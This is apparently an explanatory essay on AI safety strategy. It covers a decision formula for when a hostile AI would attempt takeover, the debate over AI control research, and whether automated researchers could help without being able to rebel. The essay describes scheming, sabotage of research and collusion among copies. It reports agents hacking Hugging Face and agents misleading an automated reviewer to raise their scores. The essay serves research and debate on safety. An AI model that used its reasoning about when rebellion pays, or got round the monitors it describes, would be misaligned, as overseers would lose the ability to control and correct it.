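The opposite error is harder to detect. If the AI has a 40% chance of succeeding but estimates it at 2%, it cooperates, and its operators may conclude that their safeguards work. The operators are then relying on a mistake that a better-informed AI wouldn't make. They might want to encourage the mistake by exaggerating their defences. This could work on a weak system for a time, but Carlsmith generally expects advanced AIs to have very accurate beliefs about the world and to be difficult to mislead.

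To work, a constraint therefore has to lower the AI's real chance of success. It helps if the AI knows its chance is low, since it then has no reason to try. This gives developers a reason to tell a hostile AI how little it could achieve, although describing their defences in detail might also show it where to attack.

### Repeated attempts, many copies and growing ability

The formula describes a single choice by a single AI. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed, the AI can try again later, so failure is worth almost as much to the AI as cooperation. If *F* is 4 instead of 0 and the other numbers keep their starting values, the threshold falls from 5% to about 1%. Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success. An AI that made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent,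 because a defence that stopped the first might stop the rest, but operators still need to know the chance of a success over the whole time they use the system.

Companies run many copies of an AI at once. The copies could divide up a plan, or one assigned to check another's work could approve something harmful. Copies of the same model are likely to be similarly aligned, so if one wants to rebel, the others probably do too. But Carlsmith points out that this doesn't guarantee they will cooperate, since each copy might want power only for itself, and operators can watch or block the messages between them.

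AIs with different goals would have to share any gains. If four of them split a prize worth 100 equally, success is worth 25 to each, and the threshold for each rises from 5% to 20%. But their combined abilities might easily raise their chances by more than that, so a plan to keep AI weak can't rely on testing one copy alone.

The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of succeeding today but expects a 50% chance after its next upgrade. The formula predicts that it will rebel now, because 10% is above its 5% threshold. But waiting would raise the expected value of rebelling from 10 to 50, so a patient AI would cooperate until the upgrade. Its good behaviour before then would be poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards. An AI that expected its next round of training to change its goals might instead act early, even with a poor chance.

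The formula can oversimplify even a single decision. Carlsmith mentions a person who turns down an option because it would be greedy compared with the others available. That reason depends on the whole set of options, so assigning separate values to success, failure and cooperation doesn't capture it well.

### Options that nobody foresaw

All these calculations assume that developers can estimate an AI's chances of success. The main objection to option control is that they can't do this for a superintelligence. Carlsmith calls this the problem of "superhuman strategies". An advanced AI might seek power in ways that people could not have thought of beforehand, or would not recognise as dangerous as it carried them out. Developers might put its chance at one in a million only because they had blocked every route they knew. Bostrom thought that a confined superintelligence would get out "sooner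 or later".

A defender can be at a disadvantage even against an opponent of equal skill. Carlsmith imagines two equally good robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The protector could have thought of any one of the possible thefts, but there may be far too many to block them all.

Limiting capabilities alone can't solve the problem, because a superintelligence made bad at planning or deception would, by definition, no longer be a superintelligence. Carlsmith sees only a limited use for capability control at that level. For instance, exactly how good the AI is at hacking may still matter if somewhat weaker AIs are defending the computers it would attack.

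Changing the environment could in principle be enough, but Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help to find and block superhuman strategies. He thinks option control could do a lot even against a superintelligence if that help comes from AIs that people have good reason to trust. AIs that might be hostile themselves could secretly side with the one they are supposed to restrain, and he calls relying on them "extremely dicey".

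Carlsmith doesn't think the first superintelligence would necessarily be able to take over the world, because slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world, partly by improving its defences. But his best guess is that even the least capable system he would call superintelligent could go through today's best safeguards against escape "like butter".

His other reply is that option control doesn't have to be perfect. If a superintelligence values cooperation at 30, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30%. Defences that reduce that chance from 60% to 20% still leave it a real opportunity to take over, but the attempt is no longer worthwhile. This reply is weaker than it looks as a defence of keeping a hostile AI in check, because it assumes the AI gets a fair amount out of cooperating. If cooperation is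 worth only 5, the threshold drops to 5%, and a 20% chance is four times that. The reply also requires a reasonable estimate of the AI's chances, which would be very hard to obtain because the AI might use strategies nobody had foreseen.

Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He advises "a lot of skepticism" towards any plan that requires people to robustly restrict the rogue options of a full superintelligence without help from trusted superhuman AIs. He is most optimistic about using option control on earlier, weaker systems, which could then help with AI safety research. Whether an AI can be useful enough for that work and still too weak to rebel is a separate question. Carlsmith wants people to rely on such limits only temporarily. They would have to use the time to develop a mature science of shaping AI motives, and have it working well before they build a superintelligence.

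## The dispute over AI control: should research assume that alignment has failed?

Carlsmith wants people to restrict the options of early AI systems and use the time to learn how to shape the motives of later ones. Research on AI control follows a similar plan. Its main proponents are Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. John Wentworth's critique, *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), begins by quoting their thesis that AI companies should make sure their safeguards rule out disaster "even if the AIs are misaligned" and deliberately work to defeat them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think this needs no fundamental research breakthrough, at least for the first "transformatively useful" AIs, such as systems that greatly speed up AI research.

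One can accept this thesis without believing that alignment has failed. Shlegeris and Greenblatt worry mainly about scheming, in which an AI performs well and looks aligned in training and tests so that it can gain power later. Greenblatt said in 2024 that he was unsure how plausible scheming was, but he recommends preparing for it.

In AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Greenblatt said that in some sense one could rename control "boxing", though he thought that was a much worse name. He has also said they chose "control" because it hints that people have to stay vigilant.

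### The case for giving control priority

Greenblatt separates two reasons for thinking that an AI is safe: it *wouldn't* do anything terrible, or it *couldn't* without getting caught. Good behaviour is poor evidence for the first, because a scheming AI behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched. Testers can check the second by telling or training a copy of the model to attack its safeguards and seeing how far it gets. As long as the copy does its best, they don't need to know the original's goals.

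Control also protects developers who have misjudged a model's motives. Shlegeris and Greenblatt imagined a company with two safety teams, one much more competent than the other. One team would try to make scheming unlikely, and the other would work on control. They would have assigned the more competent team to control to reduce the risk from powerful AI over the following eight years.

Mark Xu spent most of his time on ARC's theoretical alignment research when he wrote *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* in October 2024. He argued that people should move from one field to the other until an extra researcher would reduce the risk of catastrophe equally in both. He guessed that this would happen when about half of his readers worked on each, so a reader who worked on alignment had roughly a 45% chance of doing more good in control.

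Xu didn't show how he got from 50% to 45%, but the figures are consistent if about 9% of his readers already worked on control. For 50 out of 100 readers to work on control, 41 of the 91 in alignment would then have to move, which is 45%. Both figures rest on what he called a naive guess, so they mostly reflect how strongly he felt.

Xu compared an AI company to a hedge fund that wants to stop employees from stealing its trading strategies. A fund that hired loyal people and made the office fun, but let everyone take the strategies home on a USB stick, would look foolish to its competitors. He also thought control was much more tractable than alignment. Security professionals already know a lot about insider threats and could judge whether a control scheme made sense. Many alignment proposals depend on disputed assumptions about how neural networks think, and no comparable profession exists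 to check them.

One reader objected that Xu couldn't divide the field so neatly, because most research helps with both goals. Greenblatt agreed that sorting research projects this way wasn't very productive, and wanted to sort the reasons for believing that a particular system is safe instead.

Xu's argument also depends on how many people already work on control, because each additional person is likely to add less as a field grows. That number has changed. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) reports that 200 people attended a conference on the subject in April 2026, and that leading AI companies were putting control into practice.

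### What are controlled AIs for?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had questioned the whole approach in March 2024 in a written dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* ("X-risk" is existential risk). Habryka accepted that control might let people get useful work out of hostile AIs. But he expected any control scheme to fail eventually as the AIs became more competent, so that work would have to change the situation first, by solving alignment, making much more capable AIs controllable, or helping governments and companies agree to be careful. He saw no concrete plan for any of these.

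Greenblatt agreed that companies needed such a plan and said it would be embarrassing not to have one. He suggested that controlled AIs could help build successors trustworthy enough to take over the work. Companies could also partner with governments and use their lead to keep anyone from building more powerful AI for a long time.

Habryka also feared that companies would use controlled AIs mainly to build more capable AIs, which would leave less time for safety research. Greenblatt didn't think this was a reason for companies to avoid control, but he acknowledged that it could make control *research* harmful overall. He added that a scheming AI might deliberately help capabilities research more than safety research, and that control could prevent this.

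Another worry was that control could teach an AI to deceive. If developers catch a model in a lie and train it not to repeat it, the model may learn which lies get noticed rather than learn to be honest. Greenblatt thought developers could largely avoid this by using what they caught to improve detection rather than to train the model, at least at first.

Greenblatt gave more weight to Habryka's concern that hostile AIs would try to damage people's judgment. An AI might, for example, set employees against one another and complain to testers that inspections violated its privacy. Greenblatt expected that companies could detect and discourage most such attempts, but he thought the necessary changes might be hard to make in a large organisation.

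### Wentworth: the danger mostly lies elsewhere

Habryka asked what controlled AIs would do. Wentworth thinks they will probably do their work badly, for reasons unrelated to hostility. He distinguishes early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, from later superintelligence, which he expects to pose most of the danger. On this view, the important question about early AI is whether it solves the alignment problem for its successors. He thinks it is more likely to fail by producing "slop" than by scheming.

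Slop is work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In the disaster Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, gets a plausible but wrong answer, and builds the superintelligence. Nobody can safely test the answer beforehand. The AI may have flattered the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The answer can be wrong even if the company has correctly verified that the AI isn't scheming. Control research focuses only on deliberate subversion by early AI, so Wentworth concludes that it does little about most of the risk.

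Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he was unconvinced that control should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort, because stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seemed to him good in almost any scenario. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AI was trying to mislead people.

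One commenter applied invented numbers to Wentworth's two stages. If the first carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the second a 99% risk, humanity has a 0.9% chance of surviving both (0.9 × 0.01). If a billion dollars spent on control cut the first risk to 5%, the chance of survival would rise to 0.95%. If a billion spent on alignment instead cut the second risk to 98%, it would rise to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth the money, so the model was not an argument against control.

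But the gain from alignment is 18 times as large. Even removing the first risk completely would raise the chance of survival to only 1%. On these numbers, anyone who couldn't do both should choose alignment, which is close to Wentworth's own view.

The calculation treats the two stages as independent, but Shlegeris's reply depends on their being connected, because an early AI that secretly sabotages alignment research makes the later stage more dangerous. If control halved the first risk and also prevented enough sabotage to lower the second from 99% to 98%, the chance of survival would be 1.9%, slightly higher than with the alignment spending. So the result depends mainly on how much control would reduce sabotage.

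Early AIs may also have an easier job than Wentworth assumes. In the discussion of Xu's post, Greenblatt proposed aiming for AIs that outperform top human experts and are trustworthy enough for people to leave later safety decisions to them. He thought reaching that point with 95% confidence, using huge amounts of AI labour and mostly experimental methods, would be difficult but not impossible. Wentworth would still ask how people could tell good work from slop along the way.

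Wentworth had also criticised how Xu set priorities. He thought that complex problems usually have bottlenecks and that work on anything else is almost useless, however tractable it is. Xu answered that researchers should work where their effort reduces total risk fastest, which need not be where the risk is greatest. Xu added that nobody could reliably identify bottlenecks in advance. Wentworth accepted this as a reasonable objection in general but thought people already knew enough to identify them in this case.

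Eight months after his post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. Neither had given strong evidence on that point.

### Leike: nobody can be sure what the model could do

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, doubts that control can provide the confidence its supporters want. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, he considers two reasons a company might turn to control. One is to use a model that isn't sufficiently aligned, perhaps to automate alignment research, which Leike doesn't think works. The other is to have an extra safeguard in case a model is less aligned than it seems. He finds this reason compelling, since some safeguards require few resources and have basically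 no downside.

His argument starts from the fact that a safeguard works only if the model can't defeat it. To know how much protection they have, developers must estimate how well the model could attack the safeguard if it tried its hardest. But researchers don't understand well enough how to draw out a model's full abilities, especially on vague tasks such as subtly sabotaging research. Testers may overlook a strategy, or fail to get the model to use one it knows. If the estimate is too low, the safeguard may add very little protection.

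Habryka had raised a related problem. Language models are vastly superhuman at predicting the next piece of text, yet he knew of no way to get that performance from them on any other task. An AI might likewise have abilities that testers can't draw out but that it could use to pursue its own aims. Greenblatt replied that testers only have to be as good as the AI itself at drawing on its skills, because a skill it can't use even when it wants to escape won't help it escape.

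That makes the testers' job easier but doesn't remove Leike's doubt, because they still can't be sure they have matched the AI. They can allow for error by giving the model advantages in the test that it won't have in use, such as full knowledge of the defences. If the model still fails, they have better evidence that the defences will hold.

Leike concludes that people should solve alignment and "build something that you can actually trust". This follows only if they can be more confident about a model's motives than about its abilities. But a model may behave differently in a test than when it matters, which is a problem for tests of alignment as well as tests of ability. Uncertainty about abilities is therefore also a reason to work on both alignment and control. Leike's claim that nobody knows how well control will work on superhuman models is better supported, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt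 largely agree with it.

Leike also wrote that control added little value at the time because misalignment risk was still low. That reason has since weakened, as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI show. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argued that alignment increasingly looked solvable. But he told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that a solvable problem isn't the same as a solved one.

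### The warning that never comes

Some critics fear that control could make a catastrophe more likely by working well at first. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, which would make her fall worse. By the same reasoning, a safety measure does harm if it only delays an AI's failure until the AI is more powerful. The argument assumes that failure is certain and that later failures are worse.

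The result changes if failure is not certain. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a late one 100. A measure that only delays the failure adds 90 units of harm. If it also reduces the chance of failure to below 10%, the expected harm falls below 10 units and the measure is worth having.

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that control could increase the risk by preventing visible accidents, though he describes the argument as mostly a guess. He thinks control has little effect if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, he thinks the rest of society would stop most of the AIs that control would have stopped, because it is very hard for a single agent to take over the world. But society would stop them after a visible accident, and Kulveit expects moderately large accidents to frighten people into taking alignment seriously.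 A company that stops an AI internally has strong reasons to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed.

In the comments, Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back small and medium floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a flood that overtops the dam destroys more than it would have without the dam. He also pointed out that aviation became safer partly because fatal accidents led governments to regulate it, even where people in the industry already knew about the problems.

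The best reply is that the most dangerous plots may not cause a visible accident. An AI might secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company or sabotage alignment research, and if the company's safeguards don't catch it, perhaps nobody will. One commenter on Kulveit's post expected an AI to cause obvious damage outside the company only once it had a plausible chance of winning. Greenblatt made a related point to Xu's critics, arguing that nobody can know beforehand whether a lack of control will lead to a useful scare or a complete takeover.

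Kulveit thinks that hiding a bid for power is much harder than making one, and that even quite intelligent AIs may slip up. He denies wanting anyone to cause accidents on purpose. Much depends on how capable an AI is when it first bids for power, because the commenter's case is stronger for AIs that can hide well and Kulveit's is stronger for clumsier ones.

Both sides can draw some evidence from an incident in 2026. OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a joint investigation by Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members, along with press coverage of the hack. The hack matches Kulveit's prediction that AI would cause a visible accident well before anyone lost control of the world.

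The reaction is harder to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its training and proposed new safeguards after incidents of this kind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in the newsletter item "After the warning shots come the pleas" that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. That request falls far short of the serious action Kulveit hopes for. The investigation also shows that people who work on control can help the public learn from an accident rather than hide it.

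### What applies to weakening the model itself

The people in this dispute mostly agree that alignment and control are different things. Xu defines them separately, and Leike asks whether people should do one instead of the other. Greenblatt said he was "pretty scared" of a company whose staff confused the two, because they might stop being vigilant around a model that was safe only while somebody watched it. One of Xu's readers complained that his definitions made control almost a part of alignment. But the main disagreement is over where researchers should put their effort, and resolving it would barely change the naming dispute of 2024.

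The argument that developers might be wrong about a model's motives supports both limiting a model's capabilities and putting safeguards around a strong model. The argument that work can begin before anyone has solved alignment also supports both.

Xu's appeal to security expertise applies mainly to safeguards. A hedge fund protects its strategies with locks and access rules rather than by hiring less skilled traders. It might also prevent any one trader from learning the whole strategy, which resembles data filtering. But removing knowledge from a neural network is a problem for machine learning researchers more than for security experts.

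Leike's objection applies at least as strongly to weakened models. If developers rely on weakness alone, nothing else would stop the model from using an ability they failed to detect. Greenblatt's reply also applies, but only to what the model could do by itself. A skill that the model can't use on its own could still become dangerous if someone else trained the model to use it.

The lost-warning objection depends on how developers weaken the model. Kulveit fears that safeguards will hide problems until a much more intelligent AI causes the first serious accident, and he says he would prefer accidents to come from less capable systems. A generally weak AI that tried to rebel and failed in public would provide such a warning. But if developers removed only the skills needed for small, visible crimes, they might prevent these warnings while the AI's other abilities grew.

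Habryka's concern about teaching deception applies mostly to training a model on its failed plots. Leaving computer security out of the training data doesn't give the model that kind of practice. Unlearning happens after the model has acquired a skill, so it might carry more risk of teaching deception if the model could recognise what its developers were trying to remove.

Wentworth's criticism applies only in part to limiting capability. Removing a dangerous skill can also stop criminals from using the model, so its value doesn't depend entirely on whether early AIs scheme. But it doesn't make an AI's research correct, and weakening all of an AI's capabilities would probably make it produce more slop. Developers who want it to help align its successors would then have to find the mistakes themselves.

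## Can an AI be able enough to help and too weak to rebel?

Developers who hope that a weakened AI will help align its successors need it to be capable of useful research but unable to rebel successfully. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range of abilities in which AI systems could radically improve safety but couldn't yet disempower humanity, given the defences they would face. In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) doubts that developers could find such a range and stay in it.

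### Rogero's argument and Greenblatt's reply

Rogero begins with Ryan Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. Because AI systems run fast and companies deploy them widely, Rogero thinks these abilities might be enough to take over the world, though he is only about 60% confident of that. He is more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to question why it should solve it.

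An AI might still fail to notice that its goals conflict with those of its developers. Rogero thinks this unlikely, because any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities that the AI has to resolve. If it asked a person about every one, it would get almost nothing done. If it asks only about the substantial ones, it has to judge which those are. An AI that can do this well is good at comparing competing values, and would probably see where its own values differ from people's. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, and would probably come to understand its own.

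Rogero then considers weaker AIs. He quotes a colleague who says that even if an AI could be able enough to solve alignment but too weak to defeat humanity or design a successor that could, that level of ability would be a small target, and current tools couldn't safely hit it. Rogero concludes that the combination "feels like an unstable equilibrium at best, and an outright impossibility at worst".

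The argument gives stronger support for the claim that an AI would know it was misaligned than for the claim that it could win. A hostile AI that understands its own goals has a reason to look for an opportunity to rebel, but that understanding doesn't make it more likely to succeed. Buck Shlegeris made this point in the first comment on the post. When he imagines using misaligned AIs for safety research, he normally assumes that they know they are misaligned and that people can get useful work from them anyway. Rogero replied that he suspected any AI able to solve alignment could also escape control, and left the details for later. In another post in his series that month, he said he was 70% confident in roughly this claim.

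Greenblatt conceded part of the argument. He thought that if people relied on AIs for all safety research, those AIs would be able to take over "almost by definition". But he thought people might get a good deal of helpful labour out of AIs while keeping them under control, even if it fell short of full automation.

His main hope is still the plan he had described to Habryka, in which weaker AIs help people build successors trustworthy enough to take over. Those successors would need to be only just capable enough for the research. The AIs in his thought experiment were aligned, so their safety didn't depend on keeping them weak. He also thought AIs at that level were reasonably likely not to scheme against people even without a special effort to prevent it, though he expected more effort to improve the odds substantially.

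Rogero replied that anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. This objection would be strong if aligning an AI at the level of human experts were as hard as aligning a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks aligning the expert-level AI may be much easier, but Rogero suspects that the understanding needed to align even a weak AI thoroughly would mostly carry over to a superintelligence.

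Rogero and Greenblatt are partly talking about different goals. Rogero means an AI that fully shares human values and would keep them on reflection. Greenblatt means an AI that reliably pursues the intended aims when people leave safety research to it, even on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt himself suggested that the disagreement might come down to how Rogero was defining alignment. A weak AI could plausibly help with Greenblatt's version and be of little use for Rogero's.

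### How long a safe period could last

A simple model shows what the sweet spot would have to look like. It measures ability by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an AI completes about half the time. METR calls this the AI's time horizon. Let *U* be the horizon at which AI becomes useful for safety research, and *D* the horizon at which it could rebel successfully. Suppose the horizon doubles every *T* months. An AI that starts at *U* has a horizon of *U*·2^(*t/T*) after *t* months. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the length of the safe period:

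*t = T · log₂(D/U)*

The logarithm counts the doublings between *U* and *D*. If a successful rebellion needs a horizon eight times as long as useful research does, there are three doublings. If *D* equals *U*, there is no safe period. If *D* is smaller than *U*, AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven months in the earlier trend. The table gives the safe period for each of these rates, rounded to whole months.

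| Assumed *D/U* | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 64 | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |

The ratios in the first column are assumptions. METR's tasks cover research and software engineering, so they give some evidence about *U* but very little about *D*. One of Rogero's commenters suggested deliberately training an AI in a single dangerous skill, such as persuasion, to see whether it became dangerous. If it didn't, an AI of the same design and size trained for something else would probably be no better at that skill, unless the first one had been hiding what it could do.

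Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large gap in ability gives developers little time. Making rebellion twice as hard adds only one doubling, which is about three months at the fastest rate. If developers believe the ratio is 8, but *U* is really twice as high as they think and *D* half as high, the true ratio is 2, and at that rate they have three months instead of nine.

Developers may also misjudge how capable their AI is. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but its confidence interval ran up to 729 minutes, about 1.2 doublings higher. A developer who trusted the central estimate when the upper bound was right would lose about three and a half of the nine months. The problem gets worse as AI improves. Anthropic reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's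 tasks could measure.

The doubling time is uncertain too. METR gets 131 days when it includes models from 2023, which would give 13 months for a ratio of 8. It had human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. But a METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month earlier felt much too conservative.

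Success half the time is also the wrong standard for both thresholds. A hostile AI with little to gain from cooperating may rebel even when its chance of success is far lower, so *D* could be well below the horizon at which a rebellion would succeed half the time. Safety research may need an AI that is right much more than half the time, unless people can easily catch its mistakes. Both corrections bring *U* and *D* closer together.

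### Dumb in one particular way

Real systems have uneven abilities, so an AI need not pass through the sweet spot, as a single scale suggests it must. A comment on *AI for AI safety* notes that the idea of one capability frontier assumes capability is one-dimensional. For the materials designer, *U* and *D* measure different skills, so the system could stay safe indefinitely if only its chemistry skills improved.

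Bensinger's socially inept nanotechnology AI is appealing because its developers have to find and leave out something that rebellion requires and useful work doesn't, rather than stop at the right level of general intelligence. Experiments are needed to find out whether they can remove a single ability without damaging the rest.

Limiting an AI's capability is unusually ill-suited to alignment research. An AI that does chemistry doesn't need to know how companies monitor AI systems, but one that studies deception has to know how models deceive and how people catch them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) propose in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that automated researchers could work on better ways to monitor misaligned AIs. An AI doing this work would learn about the defences meant to contain it.

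General planning skill may be harder still to separate. A researcher has to divide a large question into steps, notice when an approach has failed, anticipate criticism and keep track of time and money. Someone plotting to escape from a laboratory needs much the same skills. Developers can leave out facts about locks or computer networks, but it's hard to see how an AI could be able to manage a six-month research project and not a six-month plot. It might lack knowledge that the plot needs, but the developers would then be relying on that gap alone, and a capable planner is good at finding missing information.

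### What automated researchers can do so far

Two studies from the summer of 2026 give some idea of where *U* lies. Both tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and got very different results.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other AI models, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. It could also read the other agents' results before trying again. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified any method that made the trained model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following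 instructions.

On each test, a method's score was the percentage by which training narrowed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 20% overall, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

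For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they only reduced the faults. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one fault, covering seven faults in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. The conditions weren't equal, because the people couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

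Another of their experiments comes closer to Greenblatt's plan of using weaker AIs to align stronger ones. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its data. A model that behaved well in audits for strategic reasons might also have scored well.

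The open-ended study produced a much worse result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the AI model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agent's papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

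The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. Both agents spent less than half their credit and exceeded the page limit. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had most of the same problems.

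Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the results fit Anthropic's description of its models in June, which could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but were much weaker at choosing goals.

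Together the studies suggest that *U* depends heavily on the kind of help people want. If alignment mostly consists of faults that a test can measure, AI is already useful. One of Rogero's commenters compared alignment to an excavation site that may have bedrock under the sand. Any number of ordinary workers can shovel sand, but breaking through the bedrock might take genius, in which case *U* would be far higher.

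Neither study measured *D*. The agents had no hostile goal or reason to rebel, so their failures at research don't show that a rebellion would fail. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. This shows that some agents will break rules to get a better score, but not how far they could get against defenders trying to stop them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, but that isn't evidence about *D* either.

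An agent that forgets its instructions within a week would probably struggle to keep a plot going for a year, which could be reassuring. The agents' strengths are less reassuring. They did best where they could clearly tell whether they had succeeded, as an AI can when it breaks into a computer. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July didn't need the judgment required to write a good conference paper. Staying hidden afterwards is harder to practise, because an AI gets no clear signal of whether people have become suspicious.

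Whether an AI can be able enough to help and too weak to rebel can depend on the kind of help. Suppose in the model, using invented numbers, that a well-defined fix requires a horizon of 8 hours, a successful rebellion 64 hours, and original alignment research 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. At METR's fastest rate, developers would have nine months of safe help with well-defined fixes, but AI would become dangerous nine months before it could do original research.

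### Competition between developers

Even if there is a range of capability in which an AI can help but is too weak to rebel, developers have to stop before they exceed it. Rogero expects the leading companies to pass through it without stopping as they compete for more capable AI. Greenblatt had described a company that spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of a takeover, beyond safety work that pays for itself. Rogero thought this described current priorities fairly accurately, and doubted that alignment could keep pace on such a budget.

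An AI that can help with safety research can usually help with capabilities research too. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If AI speeds up its own development, *T* shrinks during the safe period. For example, if three doublings take four, three and two months, developers get nine months instead of the twelve they would have expected from the first doubling.

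A careful developer can stop just below *D*, but the extra time it gains is only as long as its lead over its rivals. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and the safe period lasts nine months. If the leader stops and a rival doesn't, the rival reaches *D* three months later, so the leader gets twelve months of safe research in total. A larger lead or an agreement between developers would give it more time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, argues that people need enough time at every stage of AI development to make the next stage safe, which a single pause at the right moment wouldn't provide.

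Developers sometimes hold back. OpenAI's pauses of about two weeks were short compared with the periods in the table. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's ability to do frontier AI research. Such a limit keeps an AI below *D* only if it also applies to the company's internal versions.

The upper edge of the sweet spot also depends on how well a company is run. The comment on *AI for AI safety* distinguishes the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right from the most capable one it could deploy safely given how its staff actually coordinate. Competition could widen that difference, because a company in a hurry might skip tests or leave known gaps in its defences, which would lower *D* even if its AI became no more capable.

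### Would a weaker hostile AI cause more suffering?

*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a post from March 2026, raises a different objection to keeping AI weak. It considers only cases in which a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI) defeats humanity, and argues that a weaker one would probably cause more suffering before it won. A very powerful system might kill everyone within days, while one barely strong enough to win would have to fight a long war with cruder methods.

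A weaker superintelligence might also need people after taking over. The post compares this to factory farming, which exists because humans want meat and leather and can't yet make them as cheaply without animals. The AI might likewise use people for labour, or to satisfy a distorted preference about humans that it picked up in training. A stronger one could build whatever it wanted from scratch. The post therefore describes a "dangerous middle zone", where an AI can overpower humanity but can't do so cleanly or manage without living beings.

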